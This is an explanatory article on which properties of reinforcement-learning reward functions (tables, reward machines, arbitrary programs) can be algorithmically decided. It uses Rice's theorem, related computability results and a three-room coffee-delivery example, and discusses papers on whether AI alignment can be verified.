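# Which properties of reward functions can be decided: Rice's theorem, arbitrary code, and finite reward models

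## Reward functions as tables, machines and programs, and what Rice's theorem says

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent learns by trial and error to maximise the total of the numbers that a reward function assigns to its steps. The designer uses this function to specify the agent's purpose, and before relying on it may want to know, for instance, whether the numbers can grow without limit or whether a rewritten version still favours the same behaviour. How far an algorithm can settle such questions depends on the form of the reward function. A finite table or finite-state machine has only finitely many things to check. For arbitrary code, Rice's theorem, a computability result from the early 1950s, rules out any algorithm that always correctly answers a given question about what the code computes, unless the answer is the same for all code.

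### Markov decision processes and the three-room building

Researchers usually model the agent's surroundings as a Markov decision process (MDP). Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, build one from a finite set S of states, a finite set A of actions, the probabilities p(s'|s, a) of landing in state s' after taking action a in state s, a reward function r(s, a, s'), and a discount factor γ greater than 0 and at most 1. A policy is a rule, possibly a random one, that chooses an action in each state. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, each weighted by γ to the power of its time step:

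G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away is discounted to about 35% of its original value. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return.

A building with a hall H, a coffee room K and an office O is enough to show most of what follows. The agent has two actions. "Stay" leaves it where it is, and "move" takes it from H to K, from K to O or from O back to H. Nothing is random, the agent starts in H, and γ = 0.9.

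### Reward tables

The plainest way to write a reward is a reward table, a finite list with one number for every combination of state, action and next state. For the building the list has 3 × 2 × 3 = 18 entries, twelve of which describe impossible steps, such as staying in H and ending up in O. Suppose the designer wants coffee in the office and puts a 1 at "in K, move, arrive in O" and a 0 everywhere else. An agent that always moves then collects 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 0 and so on, and its return is

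0.9 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁷ + … = 0.9 / (1 − 0.9³) ≈ 3.32.

A table has no memory, so no table over the three rooms can reward only the first delivery. The step from K to O has the same entry every time it is taken.

### Reward machines

A reward machine adds a limited memory. It is a finite-state machine that runs alongside the MDP. At each step it reads a label, which is a short description of what just happened, then changes its internal state and outputs a reward. Formally, the simple reward machine of Toro Icarte and colleagues has a finite set U of internal states, an initial state u0, a function that maps an internal state and a label to the next internal state, and another that maps the same pair to a number. It may also have terminal states, which end the run. A separate labelling function turns each step (s, a, s') into a label. Their example is an agent on a grid of offices that earns 1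 for bringing coffee to the office without stepping on any decorations.

In the three-room building, the labels are "entered K", "entered O" and an empty label for every other step, including staying put. The table below defines two machines that read these labels. Any combination missing from the table leaves the internal state unchanged and gives a reward of 0.

| Machine | Internal state | Label | Next internal state | Reward |
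|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating | u0 | entered K | u1 | 0 |
| Repeating | u1 | entered O | u0 | 1 |
| Single-delivery | u0 | entered K | u1 | 0 |
| Single-delivery | u1 | entered O | u2 | 1 |
| Single-delivery | u2 | any | u2 | 0 |

The repeating machine gives a reward for every delivery. The single-delivery machine rewards only the first delivery, then stays in the absorbing state u2, where the reward is zero. An agent that always moves has a return of about 3.32 under the repeating machine and 0.9 under the single-delivery machine.

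The reward of the single-delivery machine depends on history, so methods that work state by state cannot use it directly. The standard remedy is the product, a larger MDP whose states are pairs of a room and an internal state. In the product, the reward depends only on the current pair, the action and the next pair, so it can be written as a table again. Toro Icarte and colleagues observe that a policy has the same expected return in the product as in the original MDP with the machine attached. *Active Finite Reward Automaton Inference and Reinforcement Learning Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2020) uses the same construction for machines with finitely many reward values.

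The two machines differ in which pairs the agent can reach from (H, u0). The repeating machine has three reachable pairs out of six: (H, u0), (K, u1) and (O, u0). Each room occurs with only one internal state, so in this building the machine's memory adds no information beyond the room, and the machine gives the same rewards as the coffee table above. The single-delivery machine has five reachable pairs out of nine, and K occurs with both u1 and u2, so its memory holds information that the room alone does not provide.

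Every table is a reward machine with a single internal state. A machine's memory is still finite. Toro Icarte and colleagues point out that a reward machine can't express a reward that depends on how many times the agent has reached some state if that count has no upper limit.

### Reward programs

Code in a general-purpose language has no such restriction. A reward program takes a transition or a whole history and returns a rational number (rational, so that comparing two rewards is an exact and finite calculation). The following one pays 1 for the first delivery, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third, and so on:

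```
def reward(history):                  # the rooms so far, in order
    n = 0
    for before, after in zip(history, history[1:]):
        if before == "K" and after == "O":
            n = n + 1
    if history[-2:] == ["K", "O"]:
        return Fraction(1, n)
    return 0
```

This reward has infinitely many different outputs, but a finite machine that reads finitely many labels has only finitely many, so no reward machine computes it. A reward machine can always be translated into a program, however. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023) gives a few lines of Python-like code that run any simple reward machine and calculate its discounted return to a chosen precision.

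Reward functions are commonly written as programs, and language models now write many of them. The survey *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) describes a family of such methods for robots, including Text2Reward, which turns a plain-language task description into executable reward code, and Eureka, which revises the code based on training results. According to the survey, generated code may be precise and still miss the intended behaviour, because the variables it can read leave out something important. *RF-Agent* (2026) includes a typical prompt, which describes the language model as a "reward engineer" and outlines a function called compute_reward that takes the positions of an object and a goal and returns a reward.

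A program that always halts and reads only a single transition between the three rooms is equivalent to a table, because a designer can run it on all 18 combinations and write down the results. This doesn't work for programs that read histories or text, which can be of any length. *RLAR* (2026), a reward system for training language models, requires the model to write a Python function whose inputs are a prompt, a response and a reference answer, all strings. *COBALT* (2026), a method for training models to write code over several attempts, uses history as well. One part of its reward is 0.1 times the difference between the share of tests that the new program passes and the best share among the earlier attempts. Nobody can list all the inputs of such functions, so a designer who wants to know how one behaves on every input has to reason about the code.

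### Decidable and confirmable properties

In computability theory, a property of programs is decidable if some algorithm always halts and correctly answers yes or no for every program in the class under discussion. It is confirmable if some algorithm eventually answers yes for exactly the programs that have the property, and may run forever on the others. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, uses "confirmable" for what textbooks usually call "computably enumerable", and compares such an algorithm to a smoke alarm, which is conclusive only when it sounds.

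Equivalently, a property is confirmable exactly when every program that has it comes with a finite certificate that a terminating check can verify, though the search for that certificate may never end. If both a property and its negation are confirmable, the property is decidable, because we can alternate between steps of the two confirming algorithms until one answers.

A total program halts with an output on every input, while a partial program may run forever on some. A property is semantic if it depends only on the function a program computes, so if two programs run forever on the same inputs and give the same outputs on the rest, either both have the property or neither does. For example, returning 1 for a delivery is a semantic property, while being eleven lines long is a syntactic one, because it depends on the program's text.

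### The halting problem

The basic undecidable question is whether a given program M halts on a given input w. Halting is confirmable, since one can run M on w and answer yes if it stops; the certificate is the number of steps. To prove that halting isn't decidable, suppose an algorithm D always halts and correctly outputs whether M halts on w. Then one could write a program G that takes the text of a program n, uses D to check whether n halts on its own text, runs forever if the output is yes, and halts if it is no. When G is run on its own text, there are two cases. If G halts, D outputs yes, so G runs forever. If G runs forever, D outputs no, so G halts. Both cases are contradictory, so there is no such D. Non-halting isn't even confirmable, because otherwise one could decide halting by alternating between the two confirming algorithms until one answered yes.

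Most accounts credit this result to Alan Turing's 1936 paper. *The origins of the halting problem* (Lucas, 2021) partly supports Jack Copeland's earlier observation that Martin Davis named the problem, and apparently first stated it explicitly, in a 1958 book.

### Rice's theorem and its proof

Henry Gordon Rice proved his theorem in a doctoral thesis of 1951 at Syracuse University and published it two years later. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, works with sets of numbers that programs enumerate. The usual modern version concerns the functions that programs compute:

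*Take any semantic property that at least one program has and at least one program lacks. No algorithm decides, for every program, whether it has the property.*

The theorem sets aside the two trivial cases, a property of all programs and a property of none, since an algorithm can handle those by always giving the same answer. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions*, which has a full proof, prints "or" in its definition of a non-trivial property where the theorem needs "and".)

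The proof is a reduction, which means a computable translation of one question into another that preserves the answer. Here it turns "does M halt on w?" into "does this program have the property?". *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) sets it out in roughly this way:

1. Call the property P, and consider the nowhere-defined function, the one that a program computes if it runs forever on every input. Assume that this function lacks P. If it has P, work with "not P" instead, which is just as semantic and just as non-trivial, and which is decidable exactly when P is.
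2. Some program has P. Let f be the function it computes.
3. Given any M and w, write a new program T. On input y, T first runs M on w and ignores the result, and then computes f(y) and returns it. Writing the text of T is a mechanical job that ends after finitely many steps, and nobody has to run M to do it.
4. If M halts on w, T always gets to its second stage. It then computes f, only more slowly, and so it has P.
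5. If M runs forever on w, T never gets to its second stage, whatever y is. It then computes the nowhere-defined function, and so it lacks P.
6. T therefore has P exactly when M halts on w. An algorithm that decided P for every program would decide the halting problem as soon as someone handed it the text of T. No algorithm decides the halting problem, so none decides P.

For the coffee reward the construction looks like this:

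```
def reward(state, action, next_state):
    run(M, w)                         # ignore the result
    if (state, next_state) == ("K", "O"):
        return 1
    return 0
```

If M halts on w, the function returns the same rewards as the coffee reward table from the three-room building, only more slowly. If M doesn't halt on w, the function never returns anything. A procedure that could decide, for every reward program, whether it returns 1 for a delivery could therefore also decide whether M halts on w.

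Real rewards for coding tasks also run another program before they return a value. The reward in *COBALT* depends on how many tests a program passes, so computing it means executing whatever program the model under training has written.

The reduction also shows that if the nowhere-defined function lacks P, then *lacking* P isn't confirmable, because an algorithm that confirmed it could also confirm non-halting. The reduction doesn't settle whether *having* P is confirmable, which depends on the property.

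Rice instead proved the theorem by showing that any non-trivial confirmable property of enumerated sets holds for the set of all non-negative integers. If a non-trivial property were decidable, both it and its negation would be confirmable, so both would hold for that set, which is impossible.

The proof works for any programming language in which programs can run other programs without a limit on time or memory. Python, C and Turing machines (the simple abstract computers of the textbooks) all qualify if we treat memory as unlimited. The property can also be simple. *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) gives the example that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it computes the function that adds 1 to a number. Computing the same reward as some reward machine is also a semantic property that some programs have and others lack, so no algorithm can decide,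 for every reward program, whether a finite machine could replace it.

When M doesn't halt, T never returns a reward, so a designer may object that T is not a reward function. If we consider only reward programs that are certain to halt, some semantic questions become decidable. For example, we can find out what a program returns on a particular input by running it. For the other questions, the reduction needs a different construction.

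### One program and all programs

Rice's theorem rules out a single algorithm that gives the right answer for every program. It doesn't rule out a proof about a particular program, though it is often misread that way. For example, we can prove that the program above, which gives rewards of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, keeps its rewards between 0 and 1, because it always returns either 0 or one divided by a whole number that is at least 1. Rice himself wrote, right after stating what his result means, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

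A yes-or-no question about programs can be undecidable only if it covers infinitely many of them. For a single program, either the algorithm that prints "yes" or the one that prints "no" is correct, so a correct algorithm exists even if we don't know which one it is. A correct algorithm also exists for any finite collection of programs.

A single program can still be hard to decide. Pérez-Acle describes a program that searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that isn't the sum of two primes, and does something forbidden only if it finds one. It is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which has been an open question since the eighteenth century. Bounded tests of up to a million steps all let it pass. A similar reward function returns 1 at step n if 2n + 4 isn't the sum of two primes, and 0 otherwise. It always halts and takes only a few lines of code, but nobody knows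 whether it ever returns 1. The obstacle is an open problem in number theory, which someone may yet solve.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) proves that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary AI system always satisfies a given judge of its behaviour. It argues that developers should therefore build systems with guarantees from the start instead of trying to verify arbitrary systems afterwards. The same lesson seems right for rewards, because the designer can usually choose how to write the reward, and can pick a form whose relevant properties an algorithm can decide.

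### Behaviour and text

The theorem covers only semantic properties. Whether a reward program contains the variable name "bonus" is a property of its text and can be checked with a text search. Whether the program halts within a thousand steps on a given input isn't semantic either, since a slower program may compute the same function, and it can be checked by running the program for a thousand steps. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, gives the example of "has n states", which is true of some Turing machines and false of others but still decidable.

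Fox thinks the AI safety literature has misapplied Rice's theorem at least once. In 2021, Alfonseca and colleagues used the theorem to argue that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent. Fox replies that intelligence plausibly depends on speed as well as outputs, since a chatbot that took a year to write each reply would hardly seem intelligent. In that case intelligence isn't a semantic property, and the theorem doesn't apply. This reply rests on a conjecture about what intelligence is, and even if it succeeds, it only reopens the question of whether such an algorithm exists. It is still a good warning to check, before citing Rice's theorem, that two programs with the same outputs always get the same verdict.

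A question that mentions a program's text can also be undecidable. One example is the property "the name 'bonus' occurs in the program and the program halts on every input". This property is syntactic, because renaming the variable can change the answer without changing the function the program computes. It's undecidable because anyone can add an unused variable called "bonus" to any program, and the new program then has the property exactly when the original halts on every input, which no algorithm can decide.

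The automatic checks that designers run on generated rewards mostly test what is easy to check. In the pipeline of *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025), a language model proposes several reward functions in Python, and basic unit tests check that each one runs and that its output has the right shape and type. With a time limit, these tests always finish, and they catch broken code, but they establish very little about what the function returns on untested inputs.

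### Five questions about a reward

Questions about untried inputs often bear on safety, and five of them recur in reward design. Once the environment and discount factor are fixed, all five are semantic, and the answer to each is yes for some reward programs and no for others. By Rice's theorem, no general method can answer any of them for arbitrary code.

1. **Is the reward bounded?** With γ below 1, a bounded reward gives every run a finite return, whereas an unbounded one may let a single rare event outweigh everything else the designer cared about.
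2. **Can the agent reach the maximal reward?** Training pushes hardest towards the behaviour with the highest pay, so the designer needs to know whether any run attains it and whether that run is the intended one.
3. **Does the reward make the same policies optimal as another reward?** A designer who tidies up or replaces a reward function usually wants the new one to favour the same behaviour as the old.
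4. **Is an added term potential-based shaping**, that is, does it have the form γΦ(s') − Φ(s) for some function Φ that assigns a number to each state? Designers add rewards for partial progress to speed up learning, and a term of this form does so without changing which policies are optimal.
5. **Does the reward depend only on what the agent observes?** If it turns on something hidden, two situations that are identical to the agent can pay differently, and the agent has no way to respond to the difference.

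## Checking whether a question about a given reward program is undecidable

Rice's theorem covers all programs, including those that run forever. Few designers would accept a reward function that sometimes never returns a number, so it is natural to hope that the five questions become decidable once somebody guarantees that the code halts. For some reward programs they do, and for others they don't. Four checks, taken in order, tell the two apart:

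1. Is the question about what the programs compute, and do some of them have the property while others lack it?
2. Does every program halt on every input?
3. Is the set of possible inputs finite, or does it contain histories, strings or whole numbers of any size?
4. If there are infinitely many inputs, can finitely many outputs settle the answer?

A correct algorithm exists for any single program, so the checks apply to a class of programs that one algorithm has to handle, such as everything a language model might write when asked for a reward function. If the answer to the first check is yes, there are four cases:

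| Do all programs halt? | Possible inputs | Do finitely many outputs settle the answer? | Is the question decidable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not guaranteed | Any | Makes no difference | No, by Rice's theorem |
| Yes | Finitely many | Yes, the full table does | Yes, by writing out the table |
| Yes | Infinitely many | Yes, and we know which outputs | Yes, by running the program on those inputs |
| Yes | Infinitely many | No | No, by the Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem |

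The first check can settle a question immediately. If every program in the class ends by clipping its output to between 0 and 1, then all their rewards are bounded, and an algorithm that always prints "yes" correctly decides whether a program's reward is bounded. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to questions about a program's text, which may be decidable or undecidable for other reasons.

### Programs that may run forever

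If a reward program isn't guaranteed to halt, even a question about a single state is undecidable, such as whether the reward for staying in the hall H is 1. The reduction used for the coffee reward also applies here, with a reward program that runs a program M on an input w before it returns anything. The reduction works even with one state and one action. If the answer is yes, running the reward program will confirm it, because the program will eventually return 1.

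The designer can't avoid this problem by first testing whether the program halts on every input, because that question is also undecidable, and no general method can confirm either a yes or a no. The guarantee has to come from how the code is written, either with a time limit or in a language where every loop fixes its number of repetitions before it starts, so every program halts. Programs in such a language compute the primitive recursive functions. Matos (2016), in *Primitive recursive functions versus partial recursive functions*, notes that this class contains every function whose running time stays below some primitive recursive bound. Those bounds can grow far beyond the number of steps any computer could carry out, so any reward that is practical to compute could in principle be rewritten using only these loops.

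### Finitely many inputs

If a program halts on every input and there are finitely many inputs, the designer can replace it with a table, as with the 18 transitions of the three-room building. The table contains everything the program computes, so the program's text no longer matters, and algorithms exist that answer all five questions for tables over a finite environment. Building the table may still take a long time.

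This only turns a question about programs into the same question about tables, and some questions about tables are undecidable. For example, suppose we number all programs in order of length. When rewards can be any whole number, no algorithm can decide whether the reward for staying in H is the number of a program that halts. None of the five questions has this problem. If the rewards can take only finitely many values, there are only finitely many tables, so every question about them is decidable.

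The set of histories can also be finite. If the building's agent chooses between two actions at each step and always stops after ten steps, it can be rewarded for at most 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,046 different histories.

Designers can sometimes make the number of possible inputs finite by restricting what the function receives. A coffee reward that takes the whole history but uses only the last two rooms has infinitely many possible inputs. If the surrounding software passes it only those two rooms, it has nine possible inputs. Changing the software is safer than inspecting the code, because no algorithm can decide, for every program that always halts, whether it ignores everything except the last two rooms.

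### Infinitely many inputs

Some questions about a reward program are easy to answer even when its inputs can be of any length. For example, we can check whether the first delivery earns 1 when the agent goes straight from H to K to O by running the program on that history. It is harder to determine whether the reward ever exceeds 1. Finding one history with a reward above 1 would prove that it does, but failing to find one wouldn't prove that it never does, however many histories we checked.

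The Kreisel–Lacombe–Shoenfield–Tseitin theorem provides a test based on this difference. Suppose an algorithm can correctly decide, for every program that halts on all inputs, whether the function the program computes has a certain property. Then each such program has a finite set of inputs that settles the answer, meaning that every other always-halting program with the same outputs on those inputs gets the same answer. Hoyrup and Rojas (2014) explain in *On the information carried by programs about the objects they compute* that a machine deciding a property of a function from its program can do no better than run the program and look at its outputs. According to *Computable analysis on the space of marked groups* (2021), Kreisel, Lacombe and Shoenfield proved the theorem in 1957, and Tseitin (also spelled Ceitin) independently proved it in a more general setting in 1962.

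To use the theorem, we look for one reward where no finite set of outputs determines whether it has the property. For boundedness, we can use the reward that is always 0, which is bounded. Let n be the number of steps in the longest history in any finite set. Another reward could return 0 for the first n steps and then n + 1, n + 2 and so on. It has the same outputs on all those histories, but it is unbounded. So boundedness is undecidable for reward programs, even if they all halt.

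This example also has a direct proof. Suppose an algorithm D decides boundedness for every reward program that always halts. By Kleene's recursion theorem, we can write a reward program that contains its own text. At step n, the program runs D on that text for n steps. If D has output "bounded" by then, the reward is n, and otherwise it is 0. The program always halts because it runs D for only n steps at step n. If D outputs "bounded" after t steps, the rewards from then on are t, t + 1, t + 2 and so on, which is unbounded. If D outputs "unbounded", the reward is always 0, so D is wrong in both cases. The theorem needs a longer construction because it covers every property.

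The fourth check can show that a question is undecidable, but not that it is decidable. If no finite set of outputs settles the answer, the question is undecidable. If some finite set does, we still need to know which one and how to compute the answer from those outputs. For example, whether the reward for the first step encodes a halting program depends on a single output but is still undecidable.

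### A reward that simulates another program

We can replace D with an arbitrary program M and get a template that works for all five questions:

```
def reward(history):
    n = len(history) - 1              # steps taken so far
    if halts_within(M, w, n):         # run M on w for at most n steps
        return changed(history)
    return 0
```

The template always halts if the function `changed` always does, because it stops running M after n steps. If M runs forever on w, the reward is 0 on every history. If M halts after t steps, the reward is 0 before step t and is given by `changed` from then on. Tests on histories shorter than t steps can't distinguish the two cases.

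For the reward that is always 0, the answer to all five questions is yes. It is bounded, the agent reaches its maximum of 0 at the first step, it makes the same policies optimal as a reward of 0, it is potential-based shaping with Φ = 0, and it depends on nothing hidden. For each question, we can choose `changed` so that the answer becomes no if M halts. The table assumes that M takes at least two steps, which we can ensure by adding idle steps, and that the history also records whether a light the agent can't see is on.

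| Question | Reward at step n once M has halted | Why the answer is now no |
|---|---|---|
| Is the reward bounded? | n | The rewards grow without limit |
| Can the agent reach the maximal reward? | 1 − 1/n | The rewards approach 1, and none is the largest |
| Does it make the same policies optimal as a reward of 0? | 1 for moving, 0 for staying | Always staying is no longer optimal |
| Is it potential-based shaping? | 1 for staying, 0 for moving | Staying in H pays 0 at first and 1 later, but γΦ(H) − Φ(H) is a single number |
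| Does it depend only on what the agent observes? | 1 if the light is on, otherwise 0 | The agent can't see the light |

In every row, the answer is yes exactly when M never halts on w. An algorithm that decided one of these questions for all reward programs that halt would therefore decide the halting problem. No algorithm can even confirm every yes answer, because it could then confirm every case in which M runs forever. These five arguments are derived here rather than taken from a published paper, but they rely only on the undecidability of the halting problem.

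Restricting the language to counted loops doesn't make these questions decidable. Matos uses a function that returns 0 if a given computation halts at exactly step t and 1 otherwise, and takes it to be primitive recursive, which means counted loops are enough to compute it. So `halts_within` needs only counted loops, and so do all five versions of `changed`. Matos also cites the older result that no algorithm can decide whether a primitive recursive function ever takes the value 0.

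The template is more useful than the theorem for such restricted languages, because the theorem is about algorithms that handle every program that always halts. *A Rice-like theorem for primitive recursive functions* (Hoyrup, 2015) shows that the theorem's conclusion can fail when an algorithm only has to handle the programs of one restricted language. Suppose the programs of that language are numbered, and h is a computable function that grows without limit, perhaps very slowly. A program has the property in question if, for every n, some program numbered at most h(n) reproduces its first n outputs. No finite set of outputs can guarantee that a program has this property, because the next output may be one that no low-numbered program gets right. But if we have the program itself, we also know its number, i. The program reproduces its own outputs, so the condition holds whenever h(n) is at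 least i. That leaves finitely many values of n to check, and each check takes finitely many runs that all halt. The property is therefore decidable, though reward designers probably don't need to know whether a reward has it.

### Which answers are confirmable

Undecidable questions differ in what a designer can still learn. Logicians sort them into levels by the form of the question. The examples below use reward programs that always halt and whose output depends only on the step number.

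| Level | Form of the question | Example | Confirmable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Σ1 | Is there an x such that …? | Does the reward ever exceed 1? | Yes |
| Π1 | Is it true for every x that …? | Is the reward always 0? | No |
| Σ2 | Is there an x such that, for every y, …? | Is the reward 0 at every step after some point? | Neither, for the hardest questions |
| Π2 | Is there, for every x, a y such that …? | Does the reward keep paying again, however late it gets? | Neither, for the hardest questions |

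The dots stand for a condition that an algorithm can decide once it has x and y. Σ2 and Π2 each contain both Σ1 and Π1, so the last column describes only the hardest questions at those two levels. Logicians call these questions complete because every other question at the same level reduces to them.

In the Σ2 example, the answer is yes if there is a step after which the program never gives another reward. If someone claims that step 500 is such a step, a reward at step 730 refutes the claim, but no amount of waiting confirms it. Waiting can't confirm a no either, since the most recent reward may have been the last. This example is one of the hardest questions in Σ2. For any program p, which may run forever on some inputs, we can write a reward program that at step n runs p on the inputs 0 to n, for n steps each, and gives a reward of 1 whenever it finds that p halts on a new input. The rewards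 stop exactly if p halts on finitely many inputs, and Matos lists the question of whether a program does so as Σ2-complete.

Some questions are lower in the arithmetical hierarchy when programs are guaranteed to halt. Whether two programs compute the same function is a Π2-complete question if they may run forever, so no algorithm can confirm every yes or every no. If both programs always halt, the question is Π1, because a single input on which their outputs differ confirms a no. But Matos finds that whether a function outputs every whole number is Π2-complete even for primitive recursive functions, which can be computed by programs that always halt.

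Some questions fall in between, such as whether a program gives reward exactly once, as the single-delivery machine does. Neither answer can always be confirmed, but an algorithm can keep updating a guess that eventually settles on the right answer. It starts with "no", switches to "yes" at the first reward and returns to "no" at the second. Until a second reward occurs, the designer can't tell from the algorithm whether its current guess is final.

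For programs that may run forever, the Rice–Shapiro theorem gives a quick test of whether a property is confirmable. Any confirmable property must meet two conditions. First, if a function has the property, so does some finite part of it, which keeps the function's outputs on finitely many inputs and is undefined elsewhere. Second, if a function has the property, so does every computable function that adds outputs to it without changing the existing ones. Halting on every input fails the first condition, since no finite part of a function is defined everywhere. Running forever on at least one input fails the second, because adding the missing outputs destroys the property. So neither answer is confirmable, and a designer can't automate the second check for arbitrary code.

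Rice–Shapiro doesn't carry over to programs that always halt. Hoyrup credits the 1958 counterexample to Richard Friedberg. With all programs numbered as before, a reward has Friedberg's property if it is always 0, or if some program whose number is smaller than the count of the reward's opening zeros reproduces those zeros and the first payment. Given program number e, one runs it on the inputs 0 to e. If all the outputs are 0, the answer is yes, because either the reward is always 0 or it pays later and program e itself is the required match. If one of the outputs is a payment, one searches for a match among the finitely many programs numbered below the count of opening zeros. Nobody could confirm from outputs alone that the zero reward has the property, since a payment may still come that no low-numbered program reproduces.

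Here the program's text gives the algorithm only a limit on how complicated the reward can be. Hoyrup and Rojas prove that, for confirming properties of such functions, this limit is the only useful information the text provides beyond the program's outputs. The template already rules out confirming a yes to any of the five questions, and access to the program's text doesn't change that.

### The dispute over guaranteed halting

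Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, claim that if an AI system is certain to halt, its alignment and other non-trivial properties are decidable. They assume a judge function that takes an input and the system's output and returns true or false. A system is aligned if the judge returns true for every input. Some questions about rewards fit this form, such as whether a reward program ever returns more than 1.

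Melo and colleagues begin their argument with neural networks that perform a fixed amount of computation and therefore always halt. The inputs have a fixed length of L bits, so one can run the network on all 2^L inputs and pass each result to the judge. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, the 2024 preprint of the article, already contains this step. Melo and colleagues accept that the check would be far too slow in practice, and add that a decidable question may still have the answer "not aligned".

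This tabulation is correct, but it requires inputs of fixed length as well as halting. The general claim drops the length condition and is false without it. For example, suppose a system reads a prompt of any length n and runs M on w for n steps. If M has not halted by then, the system replies "OK". Otherwise it prints something that the judge rejects. This system halts on every prompt, and it is aligned exactly when M never halts on w.

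The claim holds up better for agents that act in a loop. Melo and colleagues warn that calling a language model repeatedly can remove the guarantee of halting, and they propose to restore it with a global step counter or a mechanism that forces the agent into a final state. If there are finitely many possible observations at each step, a fixed step limit leaves finitely many runs to check. The limit isn't needed if the agent eventually stops whatever sequence of observations it receives. By König's lemma, a basic result about branching trees, the agent then has only finitely many possible runs, and a search will find them all. The system in the counterexample doesn't meet this condition, because it reads to the end of its prompt and would never stop on an endless one. Reward programs that read whole histories have the same problem.

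They also suggest enforcing the property when checking it would take too long. A filter passes each output to the judge and replaces any rejected output with a harmless default. This works for a limit on the size of the reward, which one can test output by output. It doesn't work directly for potential-based shaping or for a comparison of optimal policies, since those depend on relationships among many outputs.

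Gumbau Mezquita objects to the halting argument in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, using a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot published in 1950. It states that no algorithm can decide, for every sentence of first-order logic, whether the sentence is true in all finite structures. A finite structure is a finite collection of things with relations between them, such as rooms connected by doors. The proof turns a program M into a sentence that describes a run of M from its first step to its last. Some finite structure makes this sentence true exactly if M halts, so its negation is true in all finite structures exactly if M runs forever. If the negation has a counterexample, a search through larger and larger structures will find it, but no algorithm can confirm in every case that there is none.

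Gumbau Mezquita grants that exhaustive search can decide the question for any one fixed finite structure, though the search can be very slow. Gumbau Mezquita objects that such a result is too local, because an AI system that rewrites itself may end up in a different finite configuration, which the first check didn't cover.

Melo and colleagues are right for a designer with one fixed environment, finitely many inputs and a reward program that always halts. Trakhtenbrot's theorem is no obstacle in this case, because the designer needs an answer only for this structure. If the reward or the environment changes later, the designer can tabulate the new version before using it, as long as it also halts and has finitely many inputs.

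The objection matters when a designer wants a guarantee for buildings of every size. A reward program that takes the floor plan as part of its input may halt on every plan, but there are infinitely many plans, so the third check already gives the warning that Gumbau Mezquita draws from Trakhtenbrot's theorem. The designer may still find a proof that covers all buildings for one particular reward, for example by induction on the number of rooms.

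## Is the reward bounded?

A designer who asks whether a reward is bounded may have any of three questions in mind:

- Does every reward lie between −B and B, for a particular number B?
- Is there any number B for which that is true?
- Is the return bounded, meaning that one number limits the size of the return of every run?

The answers can differ. Suppose the reward at time step n is n. The reward is unbounded, yet with γ = 0.9 every run has the same finite return, 0.9 + 2 × 0.9² + 3 × 0.9³ + … = 90. Now suppose the agent in the three-room building receives a reward of 2ⁿ for its first delivery, where n is the time step, and nothing afterwards. Every run has a finite return because it includes at most one nonzero reward, but the returns have no common upper bound. The discounted reward is 2ⁿ × 0.9ⁿ = 1.8ⁿ, so the agent can always increase its return by waiting longer in H before it fetches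 the coffee.

### Why a bound matters

Much of the theory of reinforcement learning assumes a bound from the start. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, writes it into the definition of an MDP, where no reward may be larger in size than a number Rmax. With γ below 1, the return of a run is then at most

Rmax + γRmax + γ²Rmax + … = Rmax / (1 − γ).

*A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, 2026) states the same limit for expected returns and also uses the bound in the standard argument that value estimates converge. The usual method starts with any estimate V of the expected return from each state and repeatedly replaces V(s) with the expected value of r + γV(s'). Each update multiplies the largest gap between two estimates by at most γ, so repeated updates converge to a single answer. The argument needs the estimates to stay bounded, which a bounded reward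 guarantees. Without a bounded reward, the gap between the first estimate and the true values may be infinite, and multiplying it by γ would leave it infinite.

Economists often face this problem because common utility functions fall towards minus infinity as consumption approaches zero. Ma and Stachurski (2019), in *Dynamic optimal choice when rewards are unbounded below*, point out that the equation for the true values can then have several solutions. In their savings example, they solve for the expected value of the next period instead of the value of the current one. This expected value is bounded if the expected utility of income is, and the usual updates then converge.

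A bound on the reward is sufficient but not necessary. Dufour and Genadot (2017), in *On the expected total reward with unbounded returns for Markov decision processes*, prove that optimal strategies exist for some rewards that are unbounded in both directions. One of their conditions is that the expected gains from the distant future approach zero, whatever the agent does. According to *Learning-Based Cost-Aware Defense of Parallel Server Systems against Malicious Attacks* (2025), most guarantees for learning methods with unbounded rewards require fairly stringent conditions, such as rapidly decaying discount factors.

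A bound is necessary for one idealised kind of agent, which gives a positive probability to every computable environment consistent with its observations. Its utility function assigns a number to each output of the environment, much as a reward function does. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves that a computable utility function has well-defined expected values for this agent if and only if it is bounded. The probabilities can't shrink faster than some computable function of the environment's number in a list of all programs. But the largest output among the first x programs exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many x. If the utility is unbounded, the product of utility and probability therefore has an absolute value of at least 1 for infinitely many environments, and the sum doesn't converge. *Convergence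 of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) extends the result to an agent that acts and observes repeatedly.

### Tables and reward machines

The designer can bound the rewards in a table by finding the largest absolute value among its entries, so *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) treats bounded rewards in a finite MDP as no real restriction. The same method works for the outputs of a simple reward machine. In the general version that Toro Icarte and colleagues define, each internal state outputs a reward function instead of a number, but with finitely many states and actions, that function is still a finite list of values.

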